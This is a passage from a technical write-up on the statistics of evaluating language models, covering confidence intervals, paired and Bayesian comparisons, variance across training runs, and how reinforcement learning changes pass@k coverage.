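The other method is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the results. After S successes out of M, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + M − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 28 successes out of 30, both methods give about 79% to 98%.

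Both formulas are for one pass or fail result per problem, so counting several samples of a problem as separate problems would repeat the pooling mistake. With several samples per problem, the evaluator can use the standard deviation of the problems' observed pass rates and take the multiplier from the t distribution. For 30 problems, the multiplier is 2.05 instead of 1.96.

Another option is to bootstrap over problems. The evaluator draws M problems from the benchmark with replacement, keeps all the samples for each, and recomputes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed scores gives the interval. This works for pass@k and best-of-k as well as the mean, and it includes both parts of the variance because each problem is drawn with all its samples.

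In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks. They leave out other sources of variation as well. *VANTAGE-Bench* reports bootstrap intervals over test items and notes that they don't show how much a score would change with a different prompt or decoding settings.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

An unusually hard set of problems lowers every model's score, so much of the uncertainty from the choice of problems cancels out when two models are compared on the same problems. The evaluator calculates the difference between the two models' scores on each problem and averages the differences. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √M.

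Suppose two models each have success rates with a standard deviation of 0.29 across 100 problems, so each score has a standard error of 2.9 points. The difference between their scores would have a standard error of 4.1 points if the models took separate tests, but only 1.3 points if they took the same test and their success rates had a correlation of 0.9. A difference can therefore be clear even when the two models' error bars overlap.

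Gkountouras and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which resamples problems and keeps both models' results on each. After they trained a model on AMC questions without the answers, it gained 7.0 points on AIME 2024 (95% interval 3.3 to 11.0), 2.5 points on AIME 2025 (−1.9 to 6.8), and 4.7 points on all 60 problems together (2.0 to 7.7). These intervals account for the choice of problems and the sampled answers, but not for differences between training runs, because they come from only one trained model.

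A paired error bar can also apply to a narrower claim than it seems to. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, before and after reinforcement learning. On retail tasks, the success rate rose from 64.0% (standard error 4.1 points) to 67.9% (4.2 points), and they report a standard error of only 0.8 points for the 3.9-point gain.

Pairing probably explains only part of that reduction. In all five settings, the standard error of the gain matches what sampling noise alone would produce with 20 attempts per task. The standard errors of the separate scores also include variation from the choice of tasks. The figure of 0.8 therefore seems to apply only to these 98 retail tasks. The observed success rate rose on 45 of them, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37, so a different set of tasks could show a noticeably different average gain.

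### Bayesian intervals for repeated samples

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian method for evaluations with several samples per problem. Hariri and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In its simplest form, the method assumes that every value of p is equally likely on each problem before any results arrive. After c successes in n samples, the estimate of p is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The benchmark score is the average of these estimates, and its variance is

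σ² = Σ (c + 1)(n − c + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)M²].

This avoids the misleading standard error of zero for problems with no successes. After eight failures in eight attempts, the estimate of p is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

To compare two models, the evaluator divides the difference between their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A result of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the higher-scoring model is better on these problems.

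Hariri and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 30 competition problems, with 80 samples per problem from each model. They measured how many samples per problem it takes for the ranking of 11 models to match the 80-sample ranking and stay the same. On the HMMT competition, the Bayesian score took 44 samples on average, and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On BrUMO, the figures were 27 and about 49.

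These results are good evidence that pass@k is a noisy way to rank models by their single-attempt accuracy. They don't show that the Bayesian score is better than the ordinary mean, because the two always give the same ranking when every model has the same number of samples. The test also used the 80-sample mean as its reference ranking, which favours methods that estimate the mean. If a model really is worse at pass@1 but better at pass@8, the test would count that difference as an error by pass@k.

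The intervals are more useful than the faster convergence. On AIME 2025, 20 models had only 11 distinct ranks when the researchers treated neighbours as tied if the difference between them was statistically unclear. In a simulation with 30 problems, the method needed about 199 samples per problem to distinguish, with 95% confidence, between two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%.

The method has several limits:

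- It covers only sampling noise on a fixed benchmark. As n grows, σ falls to zero, even with just 30 problems.
- It pulls scores towards 50%. With four samples per problem, an observed average of 10% becomes 23%, so the result shouldn't be compared with an ordinary mean or with a Bayesian score from a different n.
- It can't correct an unrepresentative benchmark or a badly designed scoring rule, as Hariri and colleagues acknowledge.

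They also suggest replacing the neutral starting assumption with results from a related model, such as the base model's results when evaluating its fine-tuned version. In their simulations, this improved rankings when there were few new samples, but giving the old results too much weight made later rankings worse. Starting from the base model's results would be a poor choice for measuring the effect of training, because it would pull the trained model's score towards the base model's.

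### Different training runs

None of these intervals shows how much the score would change if someone repeated the training. In *Projected Distillation* (October 2026), Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues reported how large that change can be. In their method, a small model attempts problems that it usually fails, a stronger model corrects the attempts with as few changes as possible, and the small model learns from the corrections. This is a form of distillation, not reinforcement learning, but it also trains on fresh samples from a changing policy.

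Three training runs on mathematics problems, differing only in the training seed, scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500. Re-evaluating a single trained model with new seeds typically gave a standard error of only about 0.006 on the larger benchmarks.

The three scores have a mean of 0.583, a standard deviation of 0.237 and a standard error of 0.137. With only three runs, the t distribution's multiplier is 4.3, so the 95% interval for the method's average score covers every possible score from 0 to 1. A table showing only the first model's result, 0.749 ± 0.006, would be accurate about that model but very misleading about the method. Deshmukh and colleagues state which of their ± figures come from evaluation seeds and which come from training seeds.

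Training runs don't always differ this much. Gkountouras and colleagues trained a model three times on the AMC questions and got scores of 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8 on that benchmark. They report a standard deviation of 0.3 points (0.4 with the usual n − 1 formula). Their training lasted about 13 updates, compared with 250 in the distillation study, so the runs may have had less time to diverge.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, scores from repeated training runs by the same team had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Some of that was sampling noise, because each trained model's score came from its own set of samples. Re-evaluating one fixed model gave a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Variances add, so differences among the trained models contributed a standard deviation of √(1.7² − 1.2²), or 1.2 points, though this estimate is rough because there were so few runs.

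The two studies show that evaluators have to measure training variation for each method rather than assume a typical value. To do this, evaluators give each trained model one score, however many samples went into it, and divide the standard deviation of these scores by the square root of the number of training runs. This standard error covers both training and sampling noise on this benchmark. More evaluation samples can reduce the sampling noise, but only more training runs can reduce the training noise.

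### When runs either succeed or fail

Averages over a few training runs are especially unreliable when training has two very different outcomes. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on simulated control tasks. In one task, MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Each training run either learned to do this and scored about −130, or failed and scored exactly −200.

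The same algorithm averaged −178.6 over three training seeds and −144.9 over ten. Two of the three runs failed, compared with two of the ten. No single run scored close to either average.

If the true chance of success is 80%, an average over three runs can take only four values:

| Successful runs out of three | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | about −131 |
| 2 | 38% | about −154 |
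| 1 | 10% | about −177 |
| 0 | 1% | −200 |

An evaluator would therefore get a result as bad as −177 in about one attempt in ten. The share of successful runs describes these results better than the average, but it is also uncertain. For eight successes in ten, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. This still shows an improvement over the original algorithm, which failed on all ten seeds.

On another task, in which a robot arm picks up an object and moves it, one algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds. The average is about 965, even though two of the runs learned almost nothing. The distillation study's score of 0.311 might likewise be an occasional failure, or the method's results might vary widely, and three runs aren't enough to tell which.

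### The best of several runs

Developers sometimes train several models and report only the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. In the distillation study, the best of the three runs scored 17 points above their average.

Developers also often test several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Reporting only the best checkpoint's score inflates the result, just as reporting the best of several temperatures does.

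If developers plan to release the best model from several training runs, they can evaluate it again with new samples to remove the benefit of lucky draws. Using new problems also removes any advantage from having chosen a model that happened to suit the original ones. If the claim is about the training method, the developers should report all the runs and their mean. Evaluating the best model again isn't enough, because it may really be better than the others, and someone who repeats the training should still expect an average result.

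Li and colleagues checked their own selected results this way. Each search produced up to 240 candidate algorithms, trained the five finalists with three seeds each, and kept the one with the highest score. For nine combinations of task and algorithm type, they then trained and tested the winner again. The new score was lower in seven cases, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale normalised for each task, and higher in two.

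If the original scores had no upward bias, seven or more of the nine would still come out lower about 9% of the time, so the count alone is only weak evidence. But selection should produce a drop, and Li and colleagues report the new scores instead of the ones that won the search. The original algorithms had not been selected this way, so comparing them with the winning scores would have overstated the improvement.

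## Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually raises a model's mean reward, because the training optimises it. The effect on pass@k at large k is harder to predict. Some researchers have found that a trained model solves fewer problems than its starting model when both get hundreds of attempts per problem, and others have found that it solves more.

### Why the curves can cross

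Suppose that a benchmark has four problems and that training changes their success probabilities as follows.

| Problem | p before training | p after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 |

Averaging pass@k over the four problems gives these scores:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
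| Trained model | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Training doubles pass@1, and the trained model stays ahead up to k = 12. From k = 13 onwards, the starting model is ahead.

Problems A and B account for 90% of the gain in pass@1. With 16 attempts, however, the starting model also solves both almost every time, so pass@16 no longer shows this improvement. With 64 attempts, it also solves problem C 96% of the time. The only large difference left is on problem D, which the starting model usually solves and the trained model never solves.

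As k grows, the comparison depends less on how reliably each model solves ordinary problems and more on how many problems it has a near-zero chance of solving in one attempt.

Training can lower p on a problem like D even though the verifier rewards every correct answer to it. With p = 0.05, a GRPO group of eight samples contains no correct answer 66% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. Updates from other problems still change the weights and may make the approach that D requires less likely.

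### Evidence that training narrows coverage

The best-known evidence for such crossings comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared trained models with their starting models in three areas:

- In mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained each of these with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They added two models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.
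- In programming, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Code-R1 project on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the larger DeepCoder-14B on LiveCodeBench alone.
- In visual reasoning, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and tested it on MathVista and MathVision, without the multiple-choice questions.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. The temperature was 0.6, top-p was 0.95, and outputs could run to 16,384 tokens, or about twice that for DeepCoder. Each model generated 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

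The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the starting models for Oat-Zero and DAPO were up to 30 points behind at k = 1 but ahead at the largest k.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once before training and 19 afterwards, all of which it had already solved before training. On a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the Code-R1 model no longer solved four problems that had been solved before training, and it solved one new problem.

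Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and kept 821 others for testing.

| Stage | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
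| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same 300 steps, and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The later training mostly improved the model on problems it had already trained on, while reducing its coverage of new ones. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the gain in test accuracy and nearly all of the coverage.

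The starting model often overtakes the trained model by k = 256, but not always. In the same experiments, Yue and colleagues trained the model with six algorithms, and all six trained versions had a higher pass@256 than the starting model on MATH500. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six did, two of them by only one problem each.

### Checking for other explanations

A mathematics verifier checks only the final answer, so the starting model's extra successes might be lucky guesses. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The starting model had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23.

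The AIME check excluded problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The starting model solved seven of the hardest ones, with valid reasoning on five of the six that could be judged. The trained model solved six, with valid reasoning on four. These samples are small, but guessing seems to have helped the two models about equally. Measures such as CoT-Pass@K include a check of the reasoning in the score.

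Another possible explanation is that training tends to make outputs less varied, which can lower pass@k at large k. On AMC 2023 at temperature 0.6, entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the choice of tokens is) was 0.22 for the trained model and about 0.47 for the starting model. The researchers raised the trained model's temperature to 0.9 to match the starting model's entropy. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

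Even when their entropy is matched, the two models may not both be at their best settings. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found in 2021 that the best temperature rises with k, and it may rise by different amounts for the two models. A more demanding comparison would try several temperatures for each model at each k, then draw new samples at the best one.

Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained model's solutions were already in the starting model's distribution. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. They computed the starting model's perplexity on 16 of the trained model's outputs for each of two AIME problems, and the values matched those for the starting model's own most typical outputs.

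Two problems are too few for a general claim. Perplexity is also an average per token, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would produce a complete, correct solution. But the comparison shows that training had not taught the model an unfamiliar style of reasoning on those problems.

The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from a stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k they tested.

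### A trained model that stays ahead to k = 1,024

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest contrary result at large k. The researchers started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an already distilled model, and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems. They trained it in stages, raising the output limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

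With 1,024 samples per problem from each model on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, the trained model led by about 10 points at every k from 1 to 1,024. Guessing is a poor explanation for the lead, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also counted the problems that the starting model failed in all 64 attempts but the trained model solved. They found 23 on version 6 and 30 on version 5. These counts are weaker evidence than the curve, because 64 failures don't rule out a p of up to 4.6%. They also leave out any problems that the model could solve only before training, whereas pass@1024 reflects both gains and losses.

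The result still comes from one training recipe, and Yue and colleagues reported the usual crossing for DeepCoder-14B, which also began as a distilled DeepSeek model and was trained on programming problems. Starting from a distilled model therefore does not guarantee wider coverage.

### The same training from two starting points

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that the result of this comparison can depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of text, saved copies along the way, and trained those copies further in different ways. They measured pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32.

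Applying GRPO directly to a saved copy of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. This worked even for a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, whose pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. The more usual sequence, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning, was also tested. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but lowered pass@32 slightly.

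Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning could only refine those solutions. Without fine-tuning, the model had to find solutions during reinforcement learning.

The same results could also mean that whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows a model's coverage depends partly on how much coverage the model had at the start. Among copies trained on at least 10 billion tokens, the two routes ended with similar pass@32 scores. Pass@32 rose to that level under direct training and fell slightly to it when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning.

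The experiment stops at k = 32, so it also doesn't contradict the crossings that Yue and colleagues found. An evaluator who stopped at k = 8 in the four-problem example would conclude that training had widened coverage there too. A weak starting model makes this conclusion more likely, because it needs more attempts to solve the problems it rarely gets right.

The prompts also differed. Those for the saved copies included eight worked examples before each question, because the copies couldn't reliably follow instructions without them, while those for the trained models included none. This probably gave each model a fair chance, but a difference in scores could come from the prompt as well as the training.

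Results for the earliest checkpoints depended on the training seed. With an unlucky seed, the checkpoint trained on 4 billion tokens gained little on pass@1 and got worse on pass@32, although its training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run. Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs for these early checkpoints, so their figures show what direct training can achieve, and an average over all seeds would be lower.

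### Agents that search for information

When testing an agent, an evaluator can vary the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each attempt as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use at most T rounds.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. The agent could search a set of ten paragraphs. Some test questions required two independent searches. In others, called bridge questions, the second search depended on the result of the first, as when someone looks up a film's director to find the director's nationality. Mathematics problems without the search tool served as a control. Each model made 64 attempts per problem at temperature 0.7, with up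 to five searches.

| 100 problems of each type | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@64, before → after | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 42.5 → 43.3 | 84 → 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 18.6 → 27.8 | 82 → 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 36.3 → 33.5 | 77 → 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained model was slightly worse with one attempt and better with 64, the reverse of the four-problem example. Zhai and colleagues concluded that training had given the agent new capabilities on tasks that require several dependent steps.

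The evidence for this is weak. The lead at k = 64 comes from six problems, five gained and one lost. If training had no effect and each of the six was equally likely to go either way, there would be a 22% chance of a split at least this uneven. Of the mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, six were also gained or lost. The independent-search questions had the same gains and losses as the bridge questions, so the results don't show that dependent steps mattered.

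Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation gives somewhat stronger evidence. Fine-tuning the starting model on correct searches for the same 200 questions lowered its pass@64 on bridge questions to 73%. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model didn't, and failed one that the fine-tuned model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But each method had only one full training run, so the difference could come from variation between training runs rather than from the methods.

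Zhai and colleagues count a problem as within a model's capabilities if the model would eventually solve it with unlimited attempts, which means that p is above zero. This definition is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that training worked by shifting probability among strategies the starting model already had. If one of those strategies worked on a problem, p was already above zero and the problem was already within the starting model's capabilities. The data better support the more modest conclusion that training may have raised p on a few problems enough for a success to appear within 64 attempts.

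Their account of the five gained problems supports this. In each case, the starting agent found the fact it needed for the next step in its searches but didn't use it correctly. The trained agent made almost the same first search and copied the relevant name into the second.

### Agents with many turns

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for agents in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: crossing a grid in the game FrozenLake, revising programs after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL), and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). They compared each model before and after training, using the same tasks, prompts, turn limits and number of attempts, at temperature 0.6.

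The trained models stayed ahead at every k up to 128. The same was true with two other training algorithms, with models from two other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of more realistic command-line tasks. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a result that held in so many settings, although the models from before training could still overtake the trained ones beyond k = 128.

The advantage depended on the turn limit. The table shows pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained with the full limit.

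| Task | Full turn limit, before → after | A quarter of the limit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 61.6 → 72.4 | 30.3 → 28.7 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 48.3 → 59.0 | 34.0 → 29.2 |
| BFCL | 26.4 → 30.2 | 3.0 → 2.5 |
| InterCode-SQL | 33.5 → 46.0 | 23.1 → 23.1 |

Training helped on all four tasks with the full turn limit, but with a quarter of the turns it made no difference on one and lowered the score on the other three. Some FrozenLake and BFCL problems are impossible to solve in so few turns, but Zhu and colleagues calculated the highest possible scores and found that both models scored well below them.

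The researchers traced the pattern to how the trained model behaves after a mistake. When both models chose their next action from the same point in a task, the trained model chose better in only 43% of cases on FrozenLake and 47% on DeepCoder-MT. When the researchers inserted an error first, it chose better about two thirds of the time. It then finished 51% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 39% for the starting model, and 39% of the DeepCoder-MT tasks, compared with 23%. Recovering from an error uses extra turns, so a tight limit on turns removes much of the benefit.

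This also suggests how training can enable an agent to solve tasks it almost never solved before, without teaching it any new action. Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions in a row and the starting model gets each one right half the time. Its success probability is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, and its pass@128 is about 0.01%. If training raises the probability of each correct action to 0.9, the success probability becomes 12% and pass@128 is almost 100%.

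The Terminal-Bench results fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that the starting model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own, but these small differences added up to an enormous one over a whole successful attempt. The total difference doesn't translate directly into a success probability, because it compares the likelihood of particular texts and many other texts could also complete the task.

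### When only the average moves

Reinforcement learning does not increase every agent's coverage. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison on 507 tasks across five business settings, training raised the mean success rate of Qwen-3.8-27b in every setting, by 9 points on average.

By k = 5, the difference between the two models was no longer statistically clear, and at k = 20 it had almost disappeared. Both 95% intervals include zero. Milletarì and Kundu take this as a sign that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

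An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that coverage stayed the same, but the contrast with the mean matters in practice. A company whose agent gets one chance at each task would see a substantial improvement, while one that can check results automatically and retry 20 times would see very little.

The benchmark may also have left little room for pass@20 to rise, since only 35 of the 507 tasks were never solved by either model. A harder set of tasks might have shown a difference in pass@20.

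### What "can't solve" means at a finite k

Whether training narrows a model's capacity depends on what counts as capacity. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every output a nonzero probability. Strictly speaking, it can therefore solve any problem whose solution fits within the token limit, and its pass@k on such problems approaches 100% as k grows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

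Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens, which can make a model's probability of solving a problem exactly zero. The set of solvable problems then depends on the top-p threshold as well as the model. With or without top-p sampling, an experiment measures only which problems the model solves within k samples.

Suppose training had made problem D much harder but not impossible, lowering p to 0.001 instead of 0. There would still be a 94% chance that all 64 samples failed, so an evaluator would usually see the same result. But the trained model's average pass@1000 would be 0.91, and with 10,000 attempts at each problem it would almost always solve all four.

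A drop like that can still matter a lot. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.001, someone using a proof checker and a budget of 256 attempts will probably miss a proof they would almost certainly have found before. The evidence from Yue and colleagues supports this practical conclusion better than it supports a claim about what a model fundamentally can do.

As Milletarì and Kundu point out, pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and doesn't limit how well the model could perform after further training. A problem that the model solves with probability 0.001 per attempt has a pass@256 of only 23%, but further training could raise that probability to 0.9. Yue and colleagues nevertheless treat the starting model's pass@256 as an approximate upper limit and measure how far each algorithm falls short of it.

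### How many problems decide the result

When k is in the hundreds, both models solve most problems, and the gap between them comes from the few that only one of them solves. An evaluator should therefore report how many problems only the trained model solves and how many only the original model solves. If these counts are g and l out of M problems, the standard error of the change in coverage is roughly √(g + l)/M when training has no real effect.

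Neither the result on the bridge questions nor the one on AIME 2024 is convincing on its own. The gain of 4 points on the bridge questions has a standard error of √6/100, or 2.4 points. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B lost four problems and gained none, and a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

The decline on the Omni-MATH test problems is much clearer. Pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, a net loss of about 43 problems out of 821. This drop would be statistically significant unless more than 480 problems were solved by only one of the two models. It is probably the strongest evidence of narrowing in the work of Yue and colleagues, although it comes from a single training run. The pass@k curves also cross repeatedly across models and benchmarks, which strengthens the evidence because the starting model would be unlikely to come out ahead so often by chance.

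An evaluator can learn more by drawing several hundred new samples from both models on the problems that only one of them solved. The new samples have to replace the old ones rather than be added to them, because the evaluator chose these problems for their runs of failures, some of which were bad luck.

### Matching the test conditions

A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of training only if everything else is the same. Prompts are a common source of error, because a base model may solve a problem but give the answer in a form the verifier rejects. Training quickly teaches the expected format, and the resulting rise in score looks like better reasoning.

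Yue and colleagues gave the base models the same prompt as the trained models, and noticed that the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless outputs. Using this prompt puts the base models at a disadvantage, so it may exaggerate the gain at k = 1, but it can't explain why the base models were ahead at large k.

The token limit can also affect the comparison if one model writes longer solutions, because the verifier fails any output that is cut off before the answer. For agents, the turn limit matters too. On the independent-search questions that Zhai and colleagues used, the starting model's pass@1 was 31.6% with two rounds of search and 18.6% with five. The trained model scored 29.9% with two rounds and 27.8% with five. Training therefore appears to lower pass@1 by 1.7 points if the evaluator allows two rounds, but to raise it by 9.2 points if the evaluator allows five.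 Comparing the models at several limits avoids basing the conclusion on a single limit.

### What could explain the disagreement

Some of the results that seem to conflict are compatible because they describe different values of k. A trained model can score higher than its untrained version at k = 32 and lower at k = 256. This may reconcile the results of direct training on the small Harvard model with the crossings in larger models, but it can't explain a lead that lasts to k = 1,024.

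The choice of training problems is a more promising explanation for that lead. SimpleRL-Zoo trained its models on GSM8K and MATH, which include many problems the models could already solve. In the later mathematics stages of AceReason-Nemotron, Chen, Yang and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in at most six of 16 attempts. Training on hard problems rewards the model for successes that were rare, rather than for repeating approaches that already work.

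Longer training and larger groups of samples may help for the same reason. If p = 0.001, about one in 125 GRPO groups of eight contains a success, so a short run might never reinforce one. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group size from eight to 32 raised pass@128, although the starting model still scored higher. Zhu and colleagues cite later work in which prolonged training extended coverage. But more training lowered coverage in the Omni-MATH experiment, so its effect probably depends on whether training keeps including problems that the model rarely solves. Some researchers instead change the training objective to preserve coverage.

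Task length could also matter. When the task is to give a single mathematics answer, a capable starting model may already have a reasonable chance of finding most of the solutions that training would reinforce. In a task with dozens of dependent actions, small improvements in each step multiply, so success can go from practically unreachable to common. Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over several turns might help training go beyond what the starting model can do. The business-agent results show that this doesn't always happen, at least on tasks that the starting model can often complete.

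These explanations overlap, and the existing studies differ in too many ways to separate them. A direct test would train copies of one starting model on easy or hard problems, for short or long periods, with several training seeds for each combination. It would then compare every copy with the starting model on new problems, with at least 1,000 samples per problem and several temperatures. This would show which of these factors determines whether coverage grows or shrinks.

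## Training a model directly for pass@k or best-of-k

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises mean reward, which can reduce coverage at large k. Several research groups have therefore made pass@k or best-of-k the training objective. This changes how much each problem influences training and can improve the score at one k while lowering it at another.

### The gradient of pass@k

Training changes the model's weights in small steps. For one problem, the gradient of p, written ∇p, is the direction of change in the weights that raises p fastest. Since pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chain rule gives

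∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) ∇p.

In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) point out that (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail. Improving one attempt affects pass@k only if all the others fail, and the factor k appears because training improves all k attempts at once.

On a single problem, pass@k and mean reward therefore have gradients in the same direction. They differ in how they weight problems when the gradients are averaged. Under mean reward, every problem's ∇p has a weight of 1. Under pass@8, the weight is about 7.5 for a problem with p = 0.01, 0.06 for one with p = 0.5, and nearly zero for one with p = 0.9. Problems with p above 0.26 get less weight than under mean reward.

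At larger k, the weight disappears at a much lower success rate. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of k = 256. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%, so more training on it adds no coverage.

### Groups without a success

The system estimates ∇p from a group of samples because it can't compute the exact value. If p = 0.01, there is a 92% chance that all eight samples in a group fail. The estimated gradient is then zero, as it is under GRPO, so multiplying it by 7.5 has no effect.

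This affects a large share of some training sets. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in the mathematics collection DAPO-MATH-17K, and it solved fewer than half of the problems. They then trained the model on hard problems with several pass@k objectives. None made more of the problems solvable than ordinary training did, and larger values of k gave worse results.

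Their own method gives the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint in some attempts, which makes a first success more likely. The model then solved 10% more of the hard training problems, measured by pass@16 without the hint.

### Credit for a set of samples

Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO), by Walder and Karkhanis, applies the idea behind the unbiased pass@k estimator to training. It draws n samples for each problem and considers every possible group of k. In the simplest version, each sample's credit is the share of its groups that contain a success, multiplied by k/n. The update makes samples with more credit more likely.

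For example, with eight samples and k = 4, a successful sample always gets a credit of 0.5. If only one sample succeeds, it appears in three sevenths of each failed sample's groups, so each failed sample gets 0.21. If five or more samples succeed, every group of four contains a success, so all eight samples get 0.5 and the credit no longer favours the successes.

Walder and Karkhanis used a less noisy version in their experiments. It credits each sample with how much that sample raises the highest reward in each of its groups, so it also works when rewards measure degrees of success. With rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and k = 2, the best sample raises the maximum of its three pairs by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The worst sample never raises the maximum, so it gets no credit.

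They trained three models with 16 samples per problem and different values of k, using three training seeds for each. For the two larger models, the table compares training for pass@1 with training for pass@8.

| Model and test | Pass@1, trained at k = 1 → k = 8 | Pass@8, trained at k = 1 → k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 → 20.7 | 37.1 → 42.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 → 48.6 | 55.4 → 59.0 |
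| Gemma2-9B, HumanEval | 37.7 → 35.8 | 55.1 → 65.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.4 → 63.6 | 71.1 → 76.8 |

Training for pass@8 raised pass@8 by 4 to 10 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points. Each drop in pass@1 is at least twice its standard error.

Some of the Llama results can't come from a single set of samples. On HumanEval, the model trained at k = 1 gained 0.07 points from a second attempt and 1.77 from the next two, but an extra attempt can never add more than the one before it. The scores at different values of k probably come from separate samples or different checkpoints, so small differences between them mean little.

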